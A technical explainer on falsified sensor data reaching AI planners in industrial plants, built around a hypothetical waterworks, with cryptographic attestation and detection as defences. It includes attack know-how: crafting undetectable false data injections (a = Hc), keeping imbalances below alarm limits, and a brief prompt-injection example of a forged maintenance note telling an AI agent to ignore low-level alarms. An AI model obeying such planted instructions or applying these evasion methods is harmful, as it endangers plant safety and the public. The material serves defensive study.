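# Falsified sensor data in industrial AI systems, and cryptographic attestation as a defence

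## How plant measurements reach automated decisions

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the breakers of a power grid. These systems depend on telemetry, the measurements and status data that equipment sends automatically. For decades, telemetry went mainly to simple control programs and human operators. Forecasting models, optimisers and AI agents now also use it to produce schedules and commands. Anyone who can falsify the readings can therefore influence these decisions without breaking into the software that makes them.

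Cryptographic attestation is one proposed defence. A device signs its data, along with evidence about its identity and software, so that others can check where a reading came from and whether anyone has altered it since. How much protection this can give depends on the reading's route, because a reading changes form several times before any program acts on it.

### A small waterworks

In a hypothetical waterworks, one electric pump fills one tank, which supplies one town. While the pump runs, 10 litres a second flow into the tank and the town draws 8, so the tank gains 2. Flow meters measure the inflow and outflow, while the gain is calculated from the water level. The tank has vertical walls and a floor of 72 square metres, so a gain of 2 litres a second (7.2 cubic metres an hour) raises the level by 10 centimetres an hour. If nothing leaks, the gain must equal the inflow minus the outflow,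 because water that enters the tank and does not leave must still be there.

The tank is 4 metres deep and holds 288 cubic metres when full, enough for ten hours of demand with the pump off. The pump can deliver a day's demand in 19.2 hours, so it can stand idle for the other 4.8. A planner chooses the idle hours. "Planner" here means any program that turns data into a schedule, a setpoint (the target value for a controller) or an action, whether it is an optimiser, a learned controller or an AI agent. This planner uses a demand forecast, the tank level and the hourly price of electricity, and aims to rest the pump when power is most expensive without letting the tank run low.

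### From the water to the planner and back

The level reading starts with a transducer, a device that converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal. It sits at the bottom of the tank and senses the pressure of the water above it. Many such instruments output a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). If 4 mA represents an empty tank and 20 mA a full one, 2.5 metres of water in a 4-metre tank produces 14 mA. The level is therefore inferred from pressure, and it can be no more accurate than the calibration.

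The current runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short control program. The PLC turns the current into an integer, scales it to a length and often averages a few successive values to smooth out ripples. It typically keeps only the latest result. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, places this step in the middle of a control loop, in which a sensor sends a measurement, a controller compares it with a setpoint, and an actuator (a pump, valve or breaker) changes the process. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. In the waterworks, the PLC stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, even if the plan calls for it to keep running.

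A control centre requests the PLC's values at intervals; NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. Data from between two requests never leaves the site unless the PLC raises an alarm. The values usually pass through a gateway, a computer that collects readings from field devices and forwards them. The gateway may average the values again or analyse them, and it also interprets them. Under Modbus, a common industrial protocol, the tank level may be sent as just the number 250 in a numbered register, and only the gateway's configuration records that this register holds the level in centimetres.

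The readings then go to the historian, the plant's time-series database, which saves space by discarding most of them. AVEVA's *Exception reporting*, part of the manual for one such product, describes how the software that feeds the historian skips any value within a set margin of the last one it reported. AVEVA gives 1% of the instrument's span as a typical margin. For the tank that is 4 centimetres, so a steadily rising level could go unreported for 24 minutes, unless a maximum waiting time runs out first.

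The values that do arrive pass through another filter, which AVEVA's *Compression testing* calls swinging door compression. Suppose, for simplicity, that readings come hourly and the tolerance is 2 centimetres. The historian has stored a level of 2.50 metres at noon, and a reading of 2.60 arrives at one o'clock. It draws two lines from the noon point, to 2.58 and 2.62, with slopes of 8 and 12 centimetres an hour. At two o'clock the level is 2.70. The slope from noon to this reading is 10, which is between those of the two lines, so the historian discards the one o'clock reading as redundant and redraws the lines around the new one, with slopes of 9 and 11. The pump then stops, and by three o'clock the town has drawn the level down to 2.30. The slope from noon is now well outside the lines, so the historian stores the two o'clock reading and starts again from there.

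A later query for the level at one o'clock returns a value that the software has interpolated between stored points. GE says that every sample its historian stores is a true incoming sample, with no value or timestamp changed, but the curve between samples is a reconstruction. GE's *Determining Expected Value* gives the example of a filling tank. Once the level stops rising, the collector sends nothing more, and the chart shows a plateau by extending the last point forward.

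A forecasting model trained on a year of evenly spaced historian data may learn mostly from averages and interpolated values that no instrument reported. This matters for any cryptographic defence, because proof that a raw reading is genuine does not automatically extend to values computed from it.

The demand model computes its inputs from the history, such as last week's consumption at the same hour, and forecasts demand for the next day. The planner combines the forecast with the current level and the prices, and sends pump times to the control centre. The PLC switches the motor, the water moves, and the transducer measures the result.

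### What AI does with the readings, and what it may do unasked

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, groups uses of AI by their distance from the plant equipment. Some modern programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a safe state. On supervisory computers, predictive models check for early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance needs and recommend settings to operators. Language models and AI agents typically run on the business network and may use data exported from the plant.

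Predictive maintenance is one established use. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala et al., 2026) describes a neural network that used three years of current, oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature readings from industrial presses to predict failures up to a month ahead. It also gives the example of a language model that searches five years of maintenance logs for earlier faults of the same kind, even where technicians worded them differently. Such uses can involve new sensors. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) explains that nuclear plant operators would keep the existing control system and add networked, often wireless sensors beside it. The AI would read from those sensors, creating another data path with its own devices and vendors.

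In September 2026 ControlRooms launched four cooperating AI agents for chemical and energy plants, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. Its models learn how thousands of process variables normally move together, flag departures before conventional alarms fire, and help staff resolve them. Evonik reported in November 2026 that AI was helping its Oxeno chemical plants save energy. Honeywell's wording goes further. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) concerns a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International, but the vendor's term "autonomous" does not establish which commands the system may issue on its own.

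Ordinary control loops have always acted without a person's approval, and so does a model inside a PLC, because nobody could approve decisions at that speed. Maintenance forecasts and troubleshooting agents mostly advise, and a person still has to order the part or open the valve. Scheduling can work either way. The waterworks' planner could write pump times straight to the control centre, or an operator could approve each day's plan first. CISA and its partners favour keeping a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, but approval is a weaker safeguard when the operator judges the plan from the same telemetry the planner used.

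Some of the planner's inputs come from outside the plant. Demand for water depends on the weather, so the demand forecast uses data from a weather service. Electricity prices come from a market or a supplier, and a factory's planner would also use customer orders. No sensor at the plant can confirm tomorrow's electricity price, and a false price can shift the pumping hours even when every instrument on site works correctly.

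### Why a value carries no proof of its sender

The Modbus protocol has been in use since 1979 (Modbus-IDA, *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b*, 2006). In its general form, a Modbus message consists of an address, a function code (such as read or write a register), the data and an error check (Modbus-IDA, *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1a*, 2004). The error check catches electrical noise, but a forger can compute a correct one for any false value. Nothing else in the message verifies who sent it, so the receiver has to trust whatever arrives in the right format. "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level," NIST warns, which leaves an intruder free to replay old data, modify data or impersonate a sensor.

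Cryptography can supply the missing proof. Its simplest building block is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a reading from 250 to 251 gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a fingerprint. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who changes the reading can hash the new value and send both. A hash therefore protects the reading only if the receiver already has the correct fingerprint from a source the attacker cannot tamper with.

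A message authentication code adds a secret key shared by sender and receiver. The gateway computes a short tag from the reading and the key, then sends the tag with the reading. The control centre repeats the computation and checks that the two tags match. Nobody without the key can produce a matching tag for an altered reading. But the control centre also holds the key and could produce such a tag, so a match would not convince an outsider who suspects the control centre of altering the reading.

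A digital signature removes that ambiguity with a pair of keys. The signer produces the signature with a private key that no one else holds, and hands out a public key for checking it. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, including a regulator who looks at the waterworks' records years later. This is called public-key cryptography. It takes more computation than shared-key cryptography, and systems often use the two together. CISA notes in *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) that secure communication often depends on public keys even where a shared key protects most of the data.

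Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read a message, integrity means that nobody has changed it, and authenticity means that it comes from the sender it names. The waterworks may not need to hide that its tank stands at 2.5 metres, but it does need to know that its own instrument sent that figure. A signature or an authentication code provides integrity and authenticity without hiding the number. Encryption alone provides confidentiality, but with some ciphers an attacker can alter an encrypted message without being able to read it. Freshness needs separate protection, because yesterday's correctly signed reading still passes the check today unless the signature also covers a time or a counter.

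Secure versions of the old protocols exist. The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) wraps the unchanged Modbus message in TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, so that both ends prove their identity with certificates and the connection resists alteration and replay. This protects the value only while it is in transit over that connection, so it is a bare number again once it reaches the historian. Many plants still run Modbus over older serial cable. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that no standard protection exists for serial Modbus, and propose one in *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide*.

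Most plants have not switched. In February 2026 CISA published interviews with operators in water, energy, chemicals, transport and food, and MeriTalk quotes the agency as saying that secure versions have been available "for over two decades". The operators' reasons, as Help Net Security summarises them in *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, are mostly practical:

- Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did.
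- Certain protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators fear that signing would make slow devices miss the limit.
- Certificates expire, and an expired one might cause a receiver to drop a critical safety message.
- Many operators assumed that security meant encrypting everything, which would blind their own monitoring tools. Signing alone would have met that worry.

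The long life of plant equipment makes these problems worse. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and some systems run for more than 20. Old controllers may lack the memory or processing power for cryptography, and their owners often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to make any change. A PLC that the waterworks bought in 2015 could easily still be using classic Modbus in 2035.

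The usual compromise is to leave the old device unchanged and put a newer gateway in front of it that authenticates the traffic from there on. The control centre can then be confident that the reading of 250 came from the gateway, but the reading still travels from the transducer to the gateway without authentication.

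## Who can falsify the data, and at what point

The tank level passes through a transducer, a PLC, a gateway and a historian before it is used to train a model, and an attacker could change the value at any of these points. Security researchers have several names for this, which overlap because some describe how a false value enters a system and others describe its effects there.

### Five terms and their borders

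- Spoofing means making a system accept a false reading as coming from a genuine sensor. The attacker either forges the message or deceives the sensor itself.
- Input manipulation means altering the data that a planner or an already trained model reads when it decides.
- Poisoning means altering the data used to train or retrain a model, so that the model itself becomes wrong.
- False data injection is the name that researchers in power grids and control engineering use for replacing measurements with chosen false values.
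- Replay means presenting old, genuine data as current.

Several of these names can apply to the same attack. Suppose an intruder forges a message that reports a tank level of 3.5 metres when the level is really 2.5. The intruder has spoofed the level sensor, injected false data and manipulated the planner's input. The planner now calculates that the tank holds 252 cubic metres of water, enough for 8.75 hours with the pump off. It actually holds 180 cubic metres and will run dry after 6.25 hours. In a replay, the intruder would instead send readings recorded on an earlier afternoon when the tank was fuller.

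Input manipulation and poisoning are harder to tell apart. Suppose the intruder forges the outflow meter's readings for one evening, so that the town appears to draw 12 litres a second when it draws 8. The next day's forecast is too high, and the planner runs the pump through expensive hours to prepare for demand that never arrives. This input manipulation also becomes poisoning if an engineer retrains the demand model a month later on a history that includes the false evening, and the model learns a slightly wrong pattern, even if the intruder never thought about the training set. Poisoning is defined by its effect on the model, so one false evening in a year of data might not count if the retrained model comes out practically the same.

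The model also takes last week's consumption as an input, so the forged evening readings make it forecast too much again a week later, perhaps long after the intruder has left. This is still input manipulation, because the model itself has not changed. Correcting the stored readings is therefore enough to repair its later forecasts, whereas a poisoned model keeps its error until someone retrains it on corrected data.

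A miscalibrated sensor produces false data without an attacker. Each milliampere from the transducer represents 25 centimetres of water, so an instrument that has drifted 0.4 mA too high reports 2.6 metres instead of 2.5. This is a fault, and none of the five terms applies. If a technician with a grudge adjusted the calibration to produce the same error, it would be spoofing. The planner receives the same number in both cases, and a signature added after the transducer would be valid in both. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out who had touched the instrument.

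A false weather forecast is input manipulation but not spoofing, because it is not presented as a sensor reading. An intruder who orders the pump to stop has issued a false command but has not falsified any data. Reports of real incidents often do not distinguish false commands from false data.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats sensor spoofing, backdoored models and prompt injection as separate ways to misdirect a machine. A backdoored model performs normally until a trigger appears, and poisoning the training data is one way to create such a model. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads. A forged maintenance note with instructions for an AI agent to ignore low-level alarms is therefore both input manipulation and prompt injection, while a forged temperature reading is only input manipulation.

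### Four questions about an attacker

A threat model describes the attackers that a defence has to withstand. For falsified data, it should specify where in the system attackers have access, what they know, how many channels (separate streams of readings) they can write to, and what they want.

The attacker's position determines which programs receive the false value. Suppose the waterworks' planner takes the current level from the control centre and its demand history from the historian.

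| Where the false value enters | What it can mislead | What still has the true value |
|---|---|---|
| The physical signal, or the sensor's firmware (its built-in software) | The PLC and everything after it | Only other instruments, such as the flow meters |
| The PLC's program | Everything after the PLC, and possibly the PLC's own control decisions | The transducer |
| The network or the gateway | The control centre, the historian and the planner | The PLC |
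| The historian | The demand model and later reports | The PLC and the control centre |
| An external feed | The demand forecast or the price schedule | Every instrument on site |

The attacker's goal therefore limits where the attack can start. An attacker who wants to use false readings to flood the site has to get them to the PLC, which would otherwise stop the pump in time, so the attack must start in one of the top two rows. An attacker who only wants to raise the electricity bill has to get false readings to the planner, which is possible from any row. False readings in the planner are enough to run the tank dry, unless the PLC also has a rule that starts the pump when the level is low.

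Knowledge of the plant is often harder for an attacker to get than access. An intruder watching the network sees a value such as 250, with no label identifying it as a tank level. Replaying a recording of normal operation requires the least knowledge, because the data looks normal even if the attacker doesn't understand it. To invent new values that are consistent with each other, the attacker must understand roughly how the plant works.

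Whether an attacker can keep falsified readings consistent with the other sensors depends on which channels the attacker can change. While the pump runs, the two flow meters imply that the level is rising by 10 centimetres an hour. If the attacker can change only the level reading and makes it rise by 20 centimetres an hour, it contradicts the flow meters. If the attacker can also change the outflow reading from 8 litres a second to 6, all three readings agree.

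The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Centre advice on securing operational technology systems* lists geopolitical reasons, financial gain and notoriety as motives, alone or combined. At the plant, an attacker may want to cause physical damage, raise the operator's costs, make a profit or conceal something. Causing damage requires false values that provoke a wrong decision. Concealment, which usually serves one of the other aims, requires false values that stop people from making the right decision.

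### Three attackers at the waterworks

The first kind of attacker is an outsider who alters a public weather feed. This person has no access to the plant and needs only to know that people use more water in hot weather. The outsider controls one channel, but the same feed may go to every utility in the region. The attack is therefore more attractive to someone who hopes to profit from a shift in electricity demand than to someone with a grudge against one town.

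The false feed could do limited harm at the waterworks. Suppose it forecasts a mild day, but the day turns out hot and the town draws 10 litres a second instead of the expected 8. During the planned 4.8 idle hours, the tank falls by 2.4 metres, 48 centimetres more than planned. The pump delivers only 10 litres a second, so the tank cannot recover until demand drops. But the level sensor's readings remain accurate throughout. A planner that revises its schedule every hour would detect the shortfall early and restart the pump, while one that plans once a day would not.

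An insider with access to the historian knows what every stored value means and what a normal week looks like, and may be able to rewrite all the channels at once. But the historian only stores past readings. The PLC and the control centre still work from true readings, so the insider cannot directly flood or empty anything. The obvious uses of this access are to conceal something, such as a leak that someone failed to report, and to poison the next version of the demand model.

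The historian's compression makes it easier for an insider to falsify data. In the earlier example, it kept only the levels at noon (2.50 metres) and two o'clock (2.70). If the insider changes the two o'clock value to 2.90, a query for one o'clock returns 2.70 instead of 2.60. That single edit changes every interpolated value between noon and two o'clock. The insider also logs in with a valid password, so controls meant to keep outsiders out don't stop the edit. An append-only ledger is designed to counter this kind of attacker.

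An intruder on the control network can do the most, and may be able to alter readings in transit, send commands, or change the PLC's program. In *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017) found that a commercial PLC rejected firmware with a certificate they had signed themselves, but accepted changes to its control program without checking who had sent them. They then wrote hidden additions to such programs and tested them on a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Such an addition can stay inactive until, for example, a tank reaches a certain level, and then replace the readings that the PLC reports.

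The attacker in this model needs access to the PLC only once. A contractor who visits weekly could time the change to take effect between visits, so that nobody connects it to them. Some PLCs have a physical switch that blocks remote reprogramming, but Govil and colleagues observed that operators often leave it set to allow reprogramming for convenience. Encrypting network traffic would not help, because the PLC itself would send the false value over its authenticated connection.

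An intruder who can already command the pump still benefits from falsifying the readings to show a steady tank level, because operators will intervene if they see the tank emptying.

### Falsified readings in real incidents

The best-known case of falsified sensor data is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010. *417 attack code doing the man in the middle on the PLC* (2010), by the control-system security consultant Ralph Langner, describes how the code placed itself between the legitimate program on a Siemens controller and the controller's instruments. The program kept running, but on inputs that Stuxnet supplied. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) adds that the malware waited for particular process conditions, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them in a loop during the attack. The control room's screens showed normal operation,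 and any alarm software received the same recording.

Stuxnet deceived people, alarm software and the controller's own program at once by replaying readings that had once been true. A 21-second loop works when the process is steady. At the waterworks, it would freeze the tank level reading, which after an hour of filling would be 10 centimetres below the level implied by the flow meters. An attacker there would have to replay something closer to a whole earlier day.

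In January 2024, intruders used false readings to cause the harm itself at a heating facility in Ukraine, with malware called FrostyGoop. According to SecurityWeek, citing the industrial security company Dragos, the intruders sent Modbus commands to the facility's controllers. They first installed older firmware that lacked monitoring, so that operators could not see what was happening, and then made the controllers report that cold water was hot. The control logic responded correctly to the false readings, so the heating stopped and the facility pumped cold water to its customers. Of the incidents here, this is the closest to the attack that worries operators of AI planners, although the target was ordinary automation.

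The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) reports three smaller cases from that autumn. Intruders tampered with water pressure values at a water facility, which degraded service to the community. At an oil and gas company, they manipulated an automated tank gauge and set off false alarms. On a farm, they manipulated the temperature and humidity levels in a grain-drying silo, which could have become unsafe if nobody had caught it in time. The centre does not specify whether the intruders changed measured values or setpoints. The false alarms at the tank gauge suggest false readings, but an altered alarm limit would have had the same effect.

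The most serious campaign of 2026 combined several methods. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other US agencies in April and updated in July, describes attacks on internet-connected PLCs in local government, water and energy. The intruders copied the project files, which contain the controllers' programs, and then modified or deleted parts of the logic. They also manipulated the data on operators' displays. The changes disabled alarms and critical shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site the new project file kept the logic needed for normal function but added code that overrode the safe operating limits. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

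The copied files include the PLC's program, which shows an attacker how the controller uses each value and does much to explain what the 250 in a register means. Intruders were still loading their own programs onto exposed PLCs nine years after Govil and colleagues found this weakness in 2017. Among other measures, the FBI and its partners advise operators to disconnect PLCs from the internet and turn the physical switch to the position that blocks remote changes.

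None of these accounts describes a confirmed field case in which an attacker falsified readings to mislead a forecasting model, an optimiser or an AI agent. Stuxnet's recording and the altered American displays hid trouble from people, and FrostyGoop's false temperatures misled a conventional controller. The evidence for such attacks on AI systems comes from experiments.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a planner at the Ukrainian facility would have received the same false temperature as the controller, whatever the intruders intended. In the American cases, whether a planner received false data would depend on whether the intruders changed the underlying values or only the display. A successful attack on a planner could also be hard to recognise. If the waterworks paid 5% too much for electricity one month, its staff would probably blame the forecast.

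### AI-assisted intrusion in 2026

In 2026, several groups tested how far frontier AI models can get in attacking industrial systems with little or no help. The tests cover different stages of an attack, so their success rates are not comparable.

Planning is the earliest stage. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a given objective. Across 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. The models did not carry out their plans. Frenos used a fairly simple setup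 to guide them, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have raised the scores.

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, had AI models carry out attacks in its isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them, and they moved physical equipment.

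Attackers usually have to cross ordinary office networks before they reach a controller, and models have become good at that too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports a separate test in which a leading model carried out every stage of an intrusion into a real network by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built.

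Researchers at the security company Forescout had an exploit that ran their own code on one model of WAGO controller, and used Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to another. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the process also left the device permanently unusable. A dead controller may be good enough for an attacker who wants to stop a plant, but not for one who wants to feed it false readings unnoticed for a month.

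Frenos, Booz Allen and Forescout all sell security products or services, so they have some commercial interest in alarming results. The Institute has no such interest, and US agencies' observations in the field are consistent with these results. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published in August by the US National Security Agency and four partner agencies, warns of attackers who use AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers. The scripts pass for legitimate monitoring tools and can read and write the controllers' memory. The agencies judge that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time such tools require. They assess the activity so far as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

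Of the three attackers at the waterworks, the intruder gains most from AI. The insider already has access and knowledge, and the outsider with the weather feed never needed to enter the plant. For the intruder, AI makes the control network easier to reach and to understand. Thomas told Sabin that once attackers are inside, AI could help them map systems quietly and without the time limits of human hackers. This would help an intruder who has to learn how a tank normally behaves before inventing readings for it. The published figures measure planning, access and control of equipment, but not whether an AI agent can keep false readings for a tank level and two flow meters consistent for weeks while operators and detection software are watching.

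## Why false readings can pass intrusion and fault detection

An intruder who knows how the waterworks' tank behaves still has to get false readings past intrusion and fault detection software. An intrusion detection system raises an alarm on suspicious network traffic, activity on a host computer, or process behaviour. Fault detection looks for broken instruments and leaking pipes, often with the same calculations as intrusion detection. Both check for particular signs, and a plausible false number in a normal message may show none of them.

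### What each kind of detector can notice

Suppose an intruder has taken over the waterworks' gateway, which now reports a level of 260 centimetres when the tank stands at 250.

A network monitor examines traffic between machines and can flag a computer that has never contacted the PLC before, an unusual function code or a sudden burst of requests. But the gateway's message comes from the usual address at the usual time, in the correct format. Its only false part is the reading of 260, which is a common level for the tank.

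A host monitor records which programs start on a computer, which files they open and which connections they make. If it runs on the gateway, it could detect the intruder installing software there. It would miss a technician who adjusts the transducer by hand, because every computer downstream of the transducer would still behave normally.

A process monitor is the only one of the three that checks the values themselves, by comparing the readings with each other or with a model of the plant. A jump of 10 centimetres between two requests 5 seconds apart would stand out, because the tank takes an hour to rise that far. An intruder who adds the 10 centimetres gradually over a day is much harder to detect.

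In *ProvICS*, Shibbir and Tosh (2026) measured how well these three views complement each other. They built a small test plant in which a Raspberry Pi served as the PLC and another computer simulated a chemical reactor. After recording 48 hours of normal operation, they ran four attack campaigns over 22 hours, with 32 events ranging from network scanning to falsified sensor values. For each view they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. It reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error counts as an anomaly.

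Shibbir and Tosh detected 17 of the 32 events from the physical readings alone, 22 from the Modbus traffic alone and 24 from the host records alone. They detected all 32 when they added together the anomaly scores from the three sources.

The host records came from both the PLC and the supervisory computer. They form a provenance graph, which links each program to the files and connections it used and to the program that started it. "Provenance" here means the history of computer events, not the origin of a reading. In one campaign, an insider replaced the PLC's program with a version that lacked safety protections, falsified the sensor feedback, then restored the original program and deleted the historian's records of the episode. The decisive steps took place on the hosts and caused no unusual network traffic, so a network monitor would have had little to detect.

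For the perfect combined score, Shibbir and Tosh counted an event as caught if any one-minute window that overlapped it raised an alarm. But 1.4% of normal windows also raised one, which is about 20 false alarms a day for a single controller, and staff at a small waterworks might soon start to ignore them. A Raspberry Pi also runs Linux, which can log this kind of activity, while a ten-year-old PLC may have no comparable logging.

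### A false reading that balances

The best-studied process check comes from power grids. A grid's control centre has far more measurements than it strictly needs, and it uses the surplus to check them against each other. It first estimates the state, a small set of quantities from which all the others follow. In a grid, these are the voltage and phase angle at every node (engineers call a node a bus). The usual simplified model is

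z = Hx + e

where z is the list of measurements, x is the true state, e is the measurement noise, and H is a table of numbers that says how each measurement depends on the state.

At the waterworks, z has three entries: the inflow, the outflow and the gain, which the control centre calculates from the changing level. The state x contains only the true inflow and outflow, because the gain is the difference between them. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). With three measurements and two unknowns, one measurement is left over as a check.

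The estimator finds the state x̂ whose predicted measurements Hx̂ are closest to the actual measurements z, giving more weight to the more accurate instruments. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. To check for faulty readings, the control centre squares each entry of r, divides it by the variance of that instrument's noise, and adds up the results. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large the total is likely to be from noise alone.

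Suppose each of the three figures has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 litres a second, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of genuine readings. The limit is then 3.84.

| Reported inflow, outflow and gain (litres a second) | Best-fitting inflow and outflow | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 2 (true) | 10, 8 | 0 | No |
| 11, 8, 2 | 10.67, 8.33 | 33 | Yes |
| 11, 8, 3 | 11, 8 | 0 | No |
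| 11, 9, 2 | 11, 9 | 0 | No |

In the second row, an attacker has changed only the inflow reading. The flow meters give a gain of 3 litres, but the measured gain in the tank is 2. The estimator spreads the one-litre difference evenly over the three readings, so the operator learns that something is wrong but not which reading is false. In the third row, the attacker has also changed the gain reading, and the three readings balance.

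Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works in general. Let c be any error that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimated state, and let the attacker add a = Hc to the measurements. For any candidate state x,

(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx

so x + c fits the altered measurements exactly as well as x fitted the originals. If x̂ was the best fit before, x̂ + c is the best fit now, and the residual is exactly what it was. In the third row of the table, c is (1, 0) and Hc is (1, 0, 1). The result holds with any amount of noise and for any size of c. A stricter alarm limit would not help, because the altered readings are ones that a real plant in a different state could have produced.

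### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know H. At the waterworks this means knowing the balance equation and the floor area of the tank, because nobody measures the gain directly. To report a gain of 3 litres a second, the attacker must make the level reading rise by 15 centimetres an hour instead of 10. If the attacker used the wrong floor area, the figures would not balance. The project files that intruders copied from American PLCs in 2026 could supply part of this knowledge.

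The attacker also needs write access to every sensor for which Hc is not zero. Protecting only the level sensor is not enough, because the attack in the last row of the table leaves the level reading unchanged and raises both flow readings by 1. The operator has to protect two of the three sensors. Any two will do, because they determine both unknowns, and a false reading from the third would be inconsistent with them. In general, the operator needs at least as many protected measurements as there are unknowns, chosen so that together they determine the whole state.

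False data is harder to hide in a real grid than the simplified model suggests, because power flows depend nonlinearly on voltages. *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility of Conducting AC False Data* (Iranpour and Narimani, 2025) gives the corresponding condition as a = h(x_a) − h(x), where h is the full set of power-flow equations and x_a is the false state. In the paper's design, the attacker falsifies readings from one connected area of the grid. The state at the area's edge and the total power crossing that edge must stay the same. The reported flows must also add up to zero at any bus inside the area that has no generator or customer.

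Sometimes no set of false readings meets all these conditions, but an ordinary solver's failure to find one doesn't prove this, because solvers can also fail on problems that have a solution. Iranpour and Narimani therefore replace the equations with looser ones that every solution to the originals also satisfies. If the looser problem has no solution, the attack is impossible. A defender could use this test to find parts of a grid that such an attack cannot reach.

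### More relations to satisfy

Defenders can respond by checking more relations. The waterworks could add a meter for the pump's electric current and a pressure gauge on the outlet pipe. A false inflow reading would then also have to agree with the current, and a false outflow reading with the pressure. Each new instrument adds a row to H but no new unknown, so the attacker usually has to falsify one more channel to keep the readings consistent.

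Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control*, tested a defence of this kind, a detector called Water Defense, on a working water-treatment test plant in Singapore. It checks invariants, which are conditions that must hold whenever the plant is in a given state. For example, if a certain valve is open, the flow meter behind it must show a flow. Each tank also has an invariant that always applies, the same water balance as at the waterworks. Water Defense uses this balance to predict the tank's level, averages the gap between the predicted and reported levels over a number of readings, and raises an alarm if the average is too large.

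In one of their examples, an attacker fixes a tank's level reading at 790 millimetres while the real level falls. Because the reading indicates plenty of water, the PLC keeps the pump running until the tank is empty and the pump runs dry. Every message on the network is well-formed, but a level that stays constant while water flows out violates the tank's invariant.

In 2016 and 2017, teams from universities and companies attacked the plant while Water Defense ran inside its PLCs. It detected 10 of 18 attacks in 2016 and 21 of 31 in 2017. Of the eight it missed in 2016, six did not disturb the process while the teams were watching; several only blanked or froze the operators' displays. The other two involved a valve and a chemical pump that no invariant covered.

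That year Adepu and Mathur also ran the same invariants on data from the historian, and this copy caught 24 attacks. The extra three were attacks on the historian's own data, which the PLCs never received. Both copies missed several attacks in which someone briefly disconnected a signal wire, because the PLC kept using its last stored values, which were consistent with each other.

The hackfest is good evidence that invariants catch crude falsification. It is weaker evidence about careful attackers, because each team had only two or three hours for its live attacks, and many attacks changed a single reading or command. The grid experiments below address whether linked sensors also stop an attacker who tries to keep all the readings consistent.

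### Errors small enough to ignore

An attacker who cannot make the readings balance can still keep the imbalance small. With the noise assumed above, the chi-squared test at the waterworks allows an imbalance of up to 0.34 litres a second. It also checks each set of readings separately, so an attacker could keep up an imbalance of 0.3 litres a second for months.

A cumulative-sum detector has a memory. It keeps a running total S, which it updates with every new residual r:

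S = max(0, S + |r| − d)

The allowance d is the amount of error the operator considers normal. The running total S rises when the error is above d and falls when it is below, and the detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. For example, r could be the imbalance (inflow minus outflow minus gain), with d at 0.2 litres a second, a threshold of 3 and one reading a minute. Ignoring noise, an imbalance of 0.3 would then add 0.1 to S every minute and trigger the alarm after about half an hour.

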